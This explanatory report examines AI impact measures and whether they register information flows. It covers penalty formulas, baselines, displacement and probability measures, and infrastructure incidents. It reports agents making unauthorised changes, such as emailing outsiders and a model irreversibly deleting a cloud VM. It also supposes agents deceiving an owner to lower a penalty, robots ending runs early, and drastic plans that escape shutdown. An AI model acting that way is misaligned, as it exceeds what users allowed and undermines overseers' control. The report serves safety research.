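# Do Information Flows Count When Measuring an AI Agent's Impact?

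## What an impact measure is and what the question asks

An impact measure is a rule for scoring how much an agent's behaviour changes the world compared with a baseline, often the world in which the agent did nothing. The agent may be a robot, a program in a simulated maze, or a language model with access to email and databases. AI safety researchers proposed subtracting this score from the agent's reward, to give the agent a reason to do its job without disturbing much else. The idea is also called "low-impact AI" or "impact regularisation".

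Many of the early examples are set in rooms and factories, where change means that something moves or breaks. Software agents send messages and alter records, and any damage may be in a database or happen far away. Whether an impact measure counts such things depends on how its designer built it and on what "count" means.

### Why a task score is not enough

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a cleaning robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the robot could also damage the electrical socket, the walls, or something nobody thought of. Because its reward depends on only one aspect of a large environment, the robot will accept major disruption to the rest for a tiny gain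 on the task. Amodei and colleagues also expected such disruptions to be bad on average, because the world is already fairly good by human standards and a random change is more likely to make it worse than better.

A side effect is a change an agent causes that its task did not call for, and the change need not involve a physical object. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) includes a digital example alongside the vase, in which an agent that removes a computer virus should not delete files unnecessarily. In its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI asks them to minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones. Its examples are nearly all digital, and include sending emails, deleting files, widening permissions and making web requests that contain sensitive data.

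Agents still cause such changes while doing what their users asked. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models met the goal in 89.2% of 2,211 runs. They made at least one change the user had not authorised in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the goal. In 7.6% of all runs, such a change was visible outside the workspace, for example when the model emailed an external recipient.

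The 12.8% includes 45 tasks where the request was ambiguous and the model should have asked for clarification. The scoring treated the goal as met on these tasks whatever the model did. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. The benchmark records whether the user had authorised a change and whether it was visible outside the workspace, but not how much harm it did. It therefore counts an unrequested thank-you note to a customer the same as an unrequested email that loses the customer, whereas an impact measure is supposed to distinguish them.

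### Task score, penalty and weight

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote down the general form:

U = u − μR

Here U is the total the agent tries to maximize. The task score u measures how well the agent did its job, such as filtering spam. The impact measure supplies the penalty R. The weight μ (the Greek letter mu) sets how much the penalty counts relative to the task score.

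The weight has to separate intended effects from side effects, because R does not distinguish them. Krakovna and colleagues compare the vase with an omelette. Both involve breaking something irreversibly, but a robot can walk round a vase, while making an omelette requires breaking eggs. Suppose that each breakage adds 1 to R, that the shortcut through the vase is worth 0.1 points of task score, and that the omelette is worth 10. Any μ between 0.1 and 10 then produces the right behaviour in both cases. If μ is lower, the agent breaks the vase, and if it is higher, the agent doesn't make the omelette. Daniel Filan's *Test cases for impact regularisation methods* illustrates the second failure with an agent that has to grind wheat to make bread.

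When the weighted impact penalty is subtracted from the task score, a large enough task score could outweigh any amount of damage. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore put a ceiling on the task score u but not on the penalty R. If u cannot exceed 10, the weight μ is 1 and doing nothing scores zero, then no plan with an R above 10 can beat doing nothing. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight with one that the system recalibrates as it runs, which yields formal guarantees on how often the system violates its limits.

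But all of this protects only against damage that R measures. If an effect adds zero to R, the agent gets no penalty for causing it, however large μ is. So what R leaves out matters at least as much as how heavily it weighs what it includes.

### Baseline and deviation

Krakovna and colleagues split R into two separate choices: which baseline to compare the world with, and which deviation measure to use to score the difference.

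The most natural baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. It works as long as only the agent changes things. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a small simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The customer eating the sushi would be an irreversible departure from the starting state, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to prevent it. Most digital workplaces are more like this restaurant than a place where the agent acts alone, since colleagues and other programs alter the same records all day.

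Comparing with inaction removes that problem. Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is the world in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But comparing with inaction creates a new problem when the task is to prevent something. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' simulations, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase breaks in the inaction world, so after collecting its reward, the agent puts the vase back on the belt to return the world to the baseline.

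A third option, the stepwise baseline, compares the effects of each action with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at that step. The agent is penalized once for each action and gains nothing by undoing it later. The comparison has to look ahead because some effects are delayed. When an agent sets a vase on a moving belt, nothing has broken yet, so the futures with and without that action must be projected forward until the vase falls. The same is true of a command that a computer will carry out overnight.

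Stopping halfway can also do harm. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car about to enter a bend, where "do nothing" means a crash. Filan describes an agent that has built most of a nuclear power plant but not yet its safety features. Adding them counts as a large impact when measured against stopping now. Krakovna said on the podcast AXRP that toy environments usually have a well-defined "do nothing" action, unlike the real world. An agent partway through moving a company's database could also do harm by stopping.

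The choice of deviation measure determines whether information flows count. One can add up how far objects have moved (displacement), estimate how well the agent could still achieve various goals (attainable utility), or count bits. Each measure needs a description of the world, and much of the result depends on that description. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which can be described as a constant part of the room or as something that never stops changing.

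Armstrong and Levinstein proposed describing the world with a huge list of varied quantities, perhaps billions of them, and penalising the agent if its existence changes the probabilities of their values. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, which they suggest defining as the output along a specific wire. This early formal proposal therefore covered information as well as the movement of matter, because its designers included both kinds of quantity in the list.

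It is hard to see how anyone could write that list without a view about what matters. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna thought it was probably impossible to build a measure that is both useful and neutral about human values. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) similarly concludes that, without some notion of an impact's value, the deviation measures then in use make the agent perform badly and give it no incentive to cause good side effects.

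### Three questions in one

An information flow occurs when one part of the world depends on another through a signal, message or record. The question "Do information flows count?" can mean at least three things.

A signal is physical in that ink, electric charge or light carries it. The physicist Rolf Landauer (1991) made this point a slogan in *Information is physical*, and in another article he tied information to a physical representation and so to the laws of physics. Philosophers have qualified this claim. *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* distinguishes the ink marks on a page, which are physical, from what they spell out, which is not. Even Mishra (2026), in *Information Is Not Physical*, accepts that erasing a bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹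 joules.

Knowing that information flows are physical does little to help someone choose an impact measure, because everything an agent does is physical. Armstrong and Levinstein say the fundamental challenge of their approach is that merely switching an AI on rearranges particles, and the differences compound over time. A measure that counted every physical difference would penalise everything, and nobody can tell from the heat a bit gives off whether the message said "happy birthday" or "launch".

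**Does the measure register the signal itself?** Suppose an agent wrongly tells twelve people that tomorrow's meeting has moved to Leeds. A measure might count the twelve new entries in their mailboxes, or how much the messages let the readers infer about something. Either way, sending the messages adds to R, even if nobody acts on them.

A different measure might ignore the messages themselves and count only their effects, such as twelve people boarding the wrong train. This requires a model of what happens after a message leaves the agent, including how people and machines respond to it.

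An impact measure can count an agent's messages, their consequences, both or neither. A designer may well want to count only the consequences, because software agents do most of their legitimate work through messages, and a penalty on every message would penalise that work along with the damage. But counting consequences also has a drawback, as Filan's pink car example shows. An agent paints a car pink, as instructed. The owner notices and posts about it, which changes many computers and many people's mental states in ways that are hard to reverse. All of this follows from doing the task properly. If the measure penalises every difference from how the world would have been without the agent, the agent can lower its penalty by tricking the owner into not noticing.

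### Bits and mutual information

Some measures score information in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in the flip of a fair coin. Suppose someone flips such a coin in a closed room, and a lamp in the corridor outside is meant to light up for heads. An observer in the corridor has one bit of uncertainty about the coin before looking at the lamp.

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. In symbols,

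I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

where H(X) is the uncertainty about the coin and H(X | Y) is what remains, on average, after seeing the lamp. If the lamp is always right, nothing remains and the mutual information is 1 bit. If the lamp flickers at random, the whole bit remains and the mutual information is 0. If the lamp is right nine times in ten, whichever way the coin lands, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

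Mutual information does not depend on the stakes. The lamp carries one bit about the coin whether the coin decides who washes up or who inherits a house. Mutual information also measures dependence, which need not be causation. Two lamps wired to the same coin share one bit with each other, although neither affects the other. Any measure that uses mutual information to score an agent's influence, as empowerment does, has to deal with both limitations.

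### The four test actions

Filan collected test cases to compare how each proposed method would behave in the same situations, instead of judging the methods by how natural their principles look. This report uses four test actions for the same purpose, with numbers invented for illustration.

- **(a) The broken vase.** A robot arm knocks a 2 kg vase one metre, and it breaks.
- **(b) The overwritten customer table.** An agent overwrites 10,000 customer records that have no backup.
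- **(c) The leaked key.** An agent emails a secret 128-bit key to an outsider.
- **(d) The cold store.** An agent sends a one-bit command that turns off a cold store, and 40 tonnes of food spoil by morning.

In each case the agent was working on another task that did not require the action. If it had done nothing, the vase would be whole, the records intact, the key secret and the food cold.

The vase is included because almost every impact measure began with a vase example. The customer table example involves a change to digital state, meaning the contents of files, databases, accounts, settings and queues at a given moment. A similar loss occurred in the tests for *TheMCPCompany* (2025), where GPT-5 mistakenly and irreversibly deleted a virtual machine on Microsoft's cloud service Azure. In the leaked key example, unlike the table example, the owner loses no data. The key still works and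 every file is unchanged, but someone else now has a copy of the key. OpenAI gives a similar example, in which a model exposes a user's social security number by putting it in a web address.

The cold store is a cyber-physical system, meaning machinery controlled by software. The command sent to it resembles a button that Amodei and colleagues imagined, which cuts the power to a million houses. The signal is tiny and the loss comes hours later, but most people would rank that loss well above the vase. The leaked key is harder to rank because its impact depends on what it opens and what the outsider does with it.

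## Measuring how far objects move

A displacement measure adds up how far objects are from where they would have been. It suits robots because a simulator already tracks the position of every object in the room.

### Penalising a robot for moving the furniture

Ni, Ehsani and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Disturbance-Free Visual Mobile Manipulation*, trained a simulated household robot with a penalty of this kind. The robot has to drive up to an object, pick it up and carry it to a given spot, using only a depth camera and the coordinates of its goal. In one run, a robot trained without the penalty moved a silver pot from the stove to the dining table. On the way it pushed a toaster and a coffee maker off the counter, then shoved the coffee maker across the kitchen. The run still counted as a success because success depended only on where the pot ended up.

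To discourage this, the researchers measured how far each object was from its starting position and added up the distances, leaving out the object the robot was supposed to move. If d is that total, the reward at each time step becomes

r′ₜ = rₜ + λ(dₜ₋₁ − dₜ)

where r is the ordinary reward and λ (lambda) is the weight of the penalty, which they set to 15. If the robot pushes a chair 20 cm, d rises by 0.2 and the robot loses 3 points. If it pulls the chair back, it regains them. Over a whole run these gains and losses cancel, leaving a penalty of λ times the final value of d (apart from the discount that training applies to later rewards). This is the general form U = u − μR, with the starting state as the baseline. That baseline causes no trouble here because the robot is the only thing moving objects in the kitchen.

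Ni and colleagues penalised displacement rather than collisions. A simulator can detect displacement by comparing positions, but it has to compute contact forces to detect a collision. The robot also learns from what it sees, and it can see that a chair has moved but not how hard it brushed against a wall. Finally, some tasks require moving an object aside temporarily, which a displacement penalty allows as long as the robot puts the object back. The trained robots moved objects and put them back in about 5% of test runs.

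The table gives the results for rooms and objects that the robots had not seen in training. A run counted as free of disturbance if the final value of d was below about 1 cm.

| Training | Completed the task | Completed it without disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 82.7% | 35.5% |
| Penalty from the start | 18.0% | 10.5% |
| Penalty added after initial training | 80.1% | 46.5% |

Most robots that had the penalty from the start learned to pick up the target, collect the reward, and end the run about seven steps later, before they could knock anything over. The same λ worked well once the robot had learned the task, so the weight itself did not cause the problem. Ni and colleagues also tried an algorithm that adjusts the weight automatically during training. Robots trained with it completed 30.8% of tasks from one initial weight and none from another.

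Even the best of the three methods in the table left something out of place in about 40% of the runs where the robot completed its task. Many of these disturbances were small, and nearly all the successful runs pass if the threshold is raised from 1 cm to 1 m. But the vase also moves 1 m in test action (a), and d is the same whether a vase or a chair has moved that far. d also doesn't include changes that leave objects in place, so a robot would get no penalty for leaving a stove burner on.

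Robotics researchers still score how far objects move. In *RoboPRO*, Li, Eret and colleagues (2026) test simulated two-armed robots on 80 tasks in kitchens, an office and a study. They complain that earlier benchmarks flag any contact, and so treat nudging a cup 2 mm the same as knocking it off the table. RoboPRO flags a run if an object other than the target moves more than 1 cm or turns more than 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees). It also flags sustained force of more than 10 newtons on fixed furniture, which displacement alone would miss because a robot can damage a cabinet without moving it.

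The best model completed 70% of tasks in tidy scenes, and 66% without setting off a flag. In cluttered scenes, the figures were 61% and 48%. Success rates alone would miss much of the harm that clutter causes. But the flag is binary, so a cup that slides 2 cm counts the same as one that falls to the floor.

### From objects to atoms

Both benchmarks depend on someone dividing the room into objects and marking one as the target. A more general agent would need a measure that works without such a list. *Low impact*, an article on Arbital, a former website of explanatory essays, considers measuring the expected movement of all atoms relative to where they would be on average if the agent had done nothing (the "null action").

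In the article's more formal version, R is proportional to

E‖(o | π₀) − (o | πₖ)‖

Here o is the outcome, π₀ is the policy of doing nothing and πₖ is the plan under consideration. The double bars stand for the distance between two outcomes, and E stands for an average over everything the agent is unsure about. The distance cannot refer to atoms specifically, or the penalty would drop to zero as soon as the AI concluded that the world is really made of quarks. The article therefore assumes, for the sake of argument, that some general notion of distance works in any model of the world, from chess moves to quantum fields.

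This measure is appealing because a designer can't leave anything out by accident. It covers a vase's atoms even if the designer forgot about the vase, and it counts signals because sending one moves electrons.

An even simpler rule would count how many things the agent affects. This fails because every act affects everything in its future. When someone twitches a thumb, the gravitational pull of the moving atoms eventually reaches the far side of the galaxy. All actions then get the same maximum score, and the penalty no longer influences which one the agent chooses. Adding up the distances that objects move avoids this problem only if tiny influences stay tiny, so that each adds only a tiny amount to the total.

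### Why the total hits its ceiling

Tiny changes in the motion of air molecules grow with each collision. Palmer (2023), in *Superdeterminism Without Conspiracy*, repeats a calculation by the physicist Michael Berry in which a butterfly flaps its wing in the Andromeda galaxy. The flap changes the gravitational pull on an air molecule on Earth, altering the molecule's direction by about 10⁻⁹⁰ radians. The molecule travels about a thousand times its own radius between collisions, so each collision multiplies the deviation by about a thousand. After some 30 collisions, the molecule's direction is completely uncertain.

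Thirty collisions take only tens of nanoseconds. *Indeterminism and classical mechanics* (2026) gives a similar figure, concluding that the path of an individual gas molecule loses its physical meaning after about 10⁻⁸ seconds. Palmer estimates that large-scale weather takes a couple of weeks to diverge.

Adding up atoms weights each object roughly by its mass, so the score can be given in kilogram-metres (kg·m). The test vase scores 2 kg × 1 m = 2 kg·m. A room of 50 cubic metres holds about 60 kg of air, and diffusion carries each molecule about a centimetre in a second. By a rough calculation, one second after the agent does anything, the air has added nearly 1 kg·m to the score, about half as much as the vase.

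The air outside adds far more. Suppose that a month later the average kilogram of air is 1,000 km from where it would have been. The atmosphere's mass is about 5 × 10¹⁸ kg, so the total is 5 × 10²⁴ kg·m. Every action except the null action incurs this penalty. If the task is worth 10 points, the agent will do nothing unless the weight μ is below 2 × 10⁻²⁴. At that weight, the penalty for breaking the vase is less than 4 × 10⁻²⁴ points, so the agent ignores the vase.

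Arbital calls a related failure "chaotic permissiveness". If the agent is going to rearrange the whole atmosphere anyway, it incurs no extra penalty for choosing the arrangement, so it might as well make a hurricane strike wherever that helps with the task.

Testing might not reveal this problem. An AI with a crude model of the world predicts that most of its actions will affect only a few nearby things, so the penalty seems to work. If the AI later learns enough physics to see that every action moves everything, the penalty stops distinguishing between actions. By then the AI may also be too capable for anyone to switch it off.

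A very capable agent might instead try to reduce the total. It could build a weather-control system so that its later actions no longer disturb the air, or spread across galaxies to keep matter where the null action would have left it. The article also describes an agent that cures cancer and then keeps the annual number of deaths at its old level. These plans are far more drastic than the side effects the penalty was meant to prevent.

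In *Safe impact measure*, Yudkowsky (2015) asks for a measure that captures changes to every variable a human might care about, without so many false alarms that no strategy counts as low-impact. The atom total captures all of these changes, but it rates every strategy as high-impact.

### Comparing probabilities instead of positions

One way out relies on the fact that the agent cannot predict where an air molecule will be, whether it acts or not. Armstrong had used this in a LessWrong post, *the mathematics of reduced impact help needed*. Suppose an agent suspects that its action will change where next month's hurricane strikes, but has no idea how. If it estimates the difference between the two worlds directly, it gets a large number, because it expects the hurricane to be somewhere else. But it can also estimate the chance of a hurricane in Florida if it acts and the chance if it does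 not, then subtract one from the other. If both chances are 3%, the difference is zero. The second method counts only changes that the agent can foresee.

Armstrong and Levinstein used the second method in their formula:

R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

X means that the AI is switched on, and ¬X means that it is not. V stands for the values of all the quantities on the designers' list, and P for the probability that the AI assigns to those values. R is the largest gap, for any set of values, between their probability given X and their probability given ¬X. The method treats two worlds as the same if they agree on every listed quantity, even if their atoms are arranged differently. Armstrong and Levinstein call this "coarse-graining".

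In their example of a chaotic effect, an AI makes breakfast for a fickle voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits and, partly because of that, votes for Alice, who wins. The breakfast changed who governs, but they argue that it should still count as low-impact, because many other small things could also have changed the result of such a close election.

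Information also enters the measure through these lists. The list in the earlier post included every country's GDP, the ticket prices of travelling circuses and the number of lolcats (captioned cat pictures) viewed each minute. The later list includes Shanghai share prices, and the formula treats them exactly as it treats the air pressure in Dhaka. It therefore counts an information flow only if the flow foreseeably changes something on the list.

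Suppose the list includes whether the cold store is below freezing at 6 a.m., and that this is 99% likely without the agent's command and 1% likely with it. For that entry alone, R is 0.98. If the list includes nothing about the cold store, R depends on whether losing the 40 tonnes of food foreseeably changes some other entry, and the loss would not noticeably change a country's GDP.

Armstrong and Levinstein wanted to catch a superintelligent AI before it made sweeping changes to the world. They hoped that if the list had millions or billions of entries, the AI could not gain much power without disturbing some of them. A company that gives an agent access to its email and databases has to worry about much smaller harms, which such a list could easily miss.

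The choice of entries also matters in subtler ways. Arbital objects that if only foreseeable effects count, an AI might be free to release poison as long as it did not know who would be hurt. Suppose the poison will make about ten people ill in a city of a million where nobody is normally poisoned. If the list has one entry for each resident's health, no entry changes by more than about one in 100,000. But if the list has an entry for the number of poisonings in the city, the agent can foresee that this number will almost certainly change, so R is close to 1.

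The formula itself causes two further difficulties. V covers the whole list at once, and on a long list no particular combination of values is likely. With 100 unpredictable yes-or-no entries, each combination has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. Suppose the list also includes the cold store's temperature. If the agent turns off the store, the largest gap for any combination is still only about 10⁻³⁰, although the agent has changed something. Adding up the gaps over all combinations, as Armstrong's earlier post suggested, avoids this problem, and so does comparing the entries one at a time. Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of the maximum could also work.

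With either repair, the score still cannot exceed 1, because it is the difference between two probabilities. Once the agent has certainly changed one entry, changing others adds nothing. If the vase is on the list and the agent has already broken it, turning off the cold store does not raise the score. The designer could score each entry separately and add the results, but would then have to decide how much weight to give each entry.

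A commenter on the earlier post objected more generally that an AI with a coarse-grained penalty might deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel out its butterfly effects and force the world back onto the path it would have followed without the AI. Another participant replied that the predictable influence of a single event shrinks exponentially with the number of other causes the AI is unsure about, which would leave it little to cancel. Participants then discussed a yes-or-no question about whether a certain computer program ever halts, chosen so that the AI has a good chance of foreseeing drastic consequences of its answer. The answer is only one bit long, but chaos does not prevent the AI from predicting its effects, so the penalty remains, as does the incentive to cancel those effects.

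### Scoring the four test actions

The table scores the test actions by mass times distance, and gives an entry that would let coarse-graining register each one.

| Test action | Mass × distance | An entry that would register it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Broken vase | 2 kg·m | Whether the vase is whole |
| (b) Overwritten customer table | about 10⁻²³ kg·m | How many customers the company can still contact |
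| (c) Leaked key | about 10⁻²⁹ kg·m | Whether an outsider has the key |
| (d) Cold store | about 10⁻⁶ kg·m | The store's temperature at 6 a.m. |

The figures for the customer table and the key come from counting electrons. Shimizu, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) explain in *Charge discreteness and the energy efficiency of information erasure...* that a cell in a computer's working memory stores a bit as a whole number of electrons on a capacitor. If changing a bit moves 100,000 electrons by a thousandth of a millimetre, the change scores about 10⁻³¹ kg·m. At 1,000 bytes per record, the customer table holds 80 million bits, while the key holds only 128. Sending the key across a network moves more electrons, but the total is still negligible.

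For the cold store, the table assumes that the command flips a relay, moving a 1-gram contact by a millimetre. The score hardly changes overnight, because the food rots where it is. Staff then move many tonnes of it to a tip, but it would otherwise have gone to shops, so a comparison with inaction measures the distance between the tip and the shops. Delivering good food to the wrong address could produce the same score.

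No choice of weight solves the problem. If the weight were large enough to give overwriting the table a substantial penalty, the penalty for moving a paper clip by a millimetre would be about 10¹⁷ times as large.

Even the vase's score reflects how far it moves rather than the damage to it. A robot that lifted the vase and set it down unharmed a metre away would also score 2 kg·m, while one that crushed it in its gripper would score close to zero. Alex Turner, another researcher on impact measures, later argued for scoring changes in what agents can achieve instead of changes in the state of the world.

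Coarse-graining can register all four actions, but only if someone thought of the right entries beforehand. The entry for the key is usable even though the owner cannot check whether a stranger has a copy, because Armstrong and Levinstein only require the AI to estimate how likely each value is. An AI that is about to email the key to an outsider can do that easily. They also suggest scoring how easily someone could later detect that the AI had been switched on, which comes closer to counting bits.

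### The physical size of a signal

A physical measure might detect information flows if it were sensitive enough. Cass points out in *How Much Does The Internet Weigh?* that circuits represent bits as voltages, so every bit must have some mass, however small. Energy looks more promising than mass because erasing a bit must release a minimum amount of heat, known as Landauer's limit. Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025) say in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* that present-day computers use about a billion times more energy than this minimum.

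A 2 kg vase that falls one metre releases about 20 joules. Overwriting the 80 million bits of the customer table gives off at least 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules. Even a billion times that minimum is only about 0.0002 joules. The command that ruins 40 tonnes of food is a single bit, so its minimum is 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The leaked key may have no minimum, because a leak copies the key without erasing anything. As Chattopadhyay and colleagues recount, the physicist Charles Bennett showed in 1982 that a device can in principle gain and store information without giving off heat, and that only erasing it must give off heat.

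The vase ranks first by these limits, followed by the customer table, the cold store and the key. Most people would rank the cold store well above the vase.

The heat also depends on hardware details unrelated to the harm. In the model of Shimizu and colleagues, a memory cell wastes less energy erasing a bit if its capacitor is smaller or the chip is colder, and in the extreme case it reaches Landauer's limit. If the company moved its customer table to a more efficient chip, an agent that overwrote the table would give off less heat and get a smaller penalty, although the company would lose the same 10,000 records. On any given chip, overwriting the records would give off the same amount of heat whether or not the company had a backup.

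## Following a signal into machinery

The command that ruins 40 tonnes of food scores about a millionth of a kilogram-metre, because it moves only a relay contact. To make the score reflect the loss, a designer has to work out what happens after the contact moves. Incidents in power, heating and water systems show that this can take a long time, and that little of the harm may ever appear as movement.

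### Tracing a command

A command passes through five stages: message, controller, actuator, process and people. The controller is a small industrial computer that reads sensors and switches equipment. The actuator is the part that moves when the controller switches it, such as a valve, relay or motor. The process is whatever the equipment keeps going, such as cooling a room or pumping water.

For the cold store in test action (d), a trace might look like this, with invented times:

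1. Message: at 10 p.m. the agent sends the command to turn the cooling off.
2. Controller: the store's controller accepts the command and changes its setting.
3. Actuator: the relay opens and the compressor stops, all within a second.
4. Process: the air begins to warm, and by 6 a.m. the food has spoiled.
5. People: the shops get no delivery, and the company loses its stock.

Whoever traces the signal should also note, at each stage, how long the next stage takes and what could prevent it. If the store has a temperature alarm and a technician within an hour's drive, the chain probably ends at midnight with the food still frozen.

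The same interference can therefore have very different results at different sites. In late July 2026, attackers tampered with controllers at US water utilities in at least seven states. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reports that the damage depended on the controller's model, whether it ran equipment or only monitored it, what that equipment did, and whether staff could take over by hand.

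Most of the incidents below were sabotage, whereas an impact measure is meant to limit side effects. But a valve responds to a command the same way whatever the sender intended, so sabotage also shows how far the effects of an unintended command could spread.

### Machines that break

In 2007 the US Department of Homeland Security tested whether remote commands could wreck a generator. Waltman's *Aurora* puts the machine's weight at 27 tons (about 24 tonnes). The testers, at Idaho National Laboratory, operated the circuit breaker that connected the generator to the grid. According to EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, the resulting mechanical stress damaged the generator. Control Global's *Aurora is real and still not being addressed* reports that the diesel engine driving it seized, the coupling between the engine and generator broke, and the whole unit ended up as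 scrap.

A displacement measure would register this event during the test. If the whole machine jolted by a centimetre, the score would be about 240 kg·m, a noticeable penalty equal to that for 120 test vases. But if a lorry then took the wreck to a scrapyard 10 km away, the score would rise to 240 million kg·m, even though the generator would be no more damaged.

Stuxnet, a computer worm, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) analyses how it did so while the plant's operators saw normal readings. Outsiders had to infer the damage from how many centrifuges were running. *Did Stuxnet take out 1000 centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, could date the main problem only to between November 2009 and late January 2010. The problem directly affected at least 11 cascades,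 which are groups of linked centrifuges.

A centrifuge's rotor stays in place inside its casing even when it spins too fast, so a displacement measure registers almost nothing until the rotor breaks. If 1,000 rotors of 10 kg each shatter and the pieces travel 10 cm, the score is 1,000 kg·m, or 500 vases, provided the measure covers the inside of the casings.

It would also be hard to decide how many of those rotors to count. The Institute for Science and International Security cites failure rates of up to 10% a year in normal operation, so a plant with 9,000 centrifuges could lose about 225 in three months without any sabotage. A measure that uses the starting state as its baseline attributes all the breakages to the agent. Using inaction as the baseline limits the count to the extra breakages, but someone has to estimate how many rotors would have broken anyway.

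The normal readings create a separate problem, because an impact measure that takes its data from the operators' screens registers no change while the machines fail.

### Services that stop

In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity in parts of western Ukraine. SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, a North American electricity-industry body, found that the attack hit three distribution companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)* says that the attack disconnected substations, which staff had to visit and restore by hand. The attackers also blocked the customers' call centre, so people could not report outages.

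Here a displacement measure would immediately register a change, because circuit breakers have moving parts. Suppose that 100 breakers opened, each moving 10 kg of metal by 10 cm. The total is 100 kg·m, the same as for fifty broken vases, so the measure would score breaking one vase as equal to cutting off 4,500 customers. The blocked phone calls add almost nothing to the total.

The repairs would score far more than the blackout. A two-tonne van that drives to a substation 20 km away adds 40 million kg·m to the score, which is its mass multiplied by its distance from where it would otherwise have been. When the van returns to the depot, that figure falls back to zero. The score therefore depends heavily on whether someone measures it at noon or in the evening, although the customers have lost the same hours of electricity.

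Even less moved when hackers cut off heating in Lviv in January 2024. Engadget's *Russia-linked hackers cut heat to 600 Ukrainian apartment buildings* cites an analysis by the security company Dragos, which found that residents of over 600 apartment buildings had no heating for two days in freezing weather. Ukraine's security service told The Record that more than 600 households were affected. An apartment building may hold dozens of households, so the discrepancy greatly changes the estimate of harm. It hardly changes the displacement score, because the radiators stayed in place and cold water takes up about as much space in them as hot water. A resident who sat at home would add nothing to the score, while one who weighed 70 kg and went to stay with relatives 5 km away would add 350,000 kg·m.

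The event that most resembles a side effect is the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024, which involved no attacker. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent out a file that crashed the computers it was supposed to protect. The company's *Executive Summary* (2024) describes the file as a configuration update released as part of regular operations. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the file was live for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* cites Microsoft's estimate that it affected about 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown* reports that television stations went off air, hospitals cancelled appointments and air travel was in disarray.

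The crashed computers did not move, so the score would start to climb only when people and vehicles failed to set off, and then it would be enormous. The television stations would add hardly anything to it. A 60-tonne airliner that sits at the gate when it should be 1,000 km away scores 60 billion kg·m. A 70 kg patient who stays at home because a hospital 5 km away has cancelled an appointment scores 350,000 kg·m. The delayed flight counts about 170,000 times as much as the cancelled appointment, even if the flight was carrying parcels and the patient needed chemotherapy.

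### Incidents of 2025 and 2026, and AI's part in them

On 29 December 2025, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a plant supplying heat to almost half a million customers. Poland's national computer emergency team, CERT Polska, described the attacks a month later in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*. At the farms, the attackers disabled the controllers that link each site to the regional grid operator. The operator lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. At the heat plant, security software blocked an attempt to destroy data.

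The farms' displacement score is close to zero at any time, because the turbines turned just as they would have without the attack. But the grid operator lost the ability to intervene if something went wrong. CERT Polska judged that the Polish grid would have remained stable even if all 30 farms had stopped, so a low score for the farms may be reasonable. However, the displacement measure doesn't take the state of the grid into account, and the score would be the same if the farms had been essential.

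A smaller heat plant came closer to serious harm the same month. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) says an attack shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system. The plant's operators reacted quickly, and the 50,000 residents it serves kept their heating.

During the July 2026 attacks on US water systems, utilities reported flooding and lost pressure to the FBI. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* that officials in some towns told residents to boil their water as a precaution. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, counted over 100 targeted systems that month, with no significant disruption.

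A displacement measure would rank these effects badly. If 500 tonnes of water flood a field 100 metres away, the score is 50 million kg·m. Losing pressure is also dangerous because, as the FBI and EPA explain, it could let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. If ten litres seep in and travel a metre, the score is only 10 kg·m, even though they could make a whole street ill.

AI had some part in several recent attacks, but mostly as a tool for people:

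- In Poland, CERT Polska concluded that a language model had probably written most of one data-destroying script. The attackers used that script against the manufacturing company, and not at the farms or heat plants.
- In Monterrey, Mexico, an intruder broke into the water utility's office systems around January 2026. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* found that Anthropic's Claude had helped plan the intrusion and develop the tools, while OpenAI's GPT models did analytical work. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026) records only an attempt to breach the utility's control systems.
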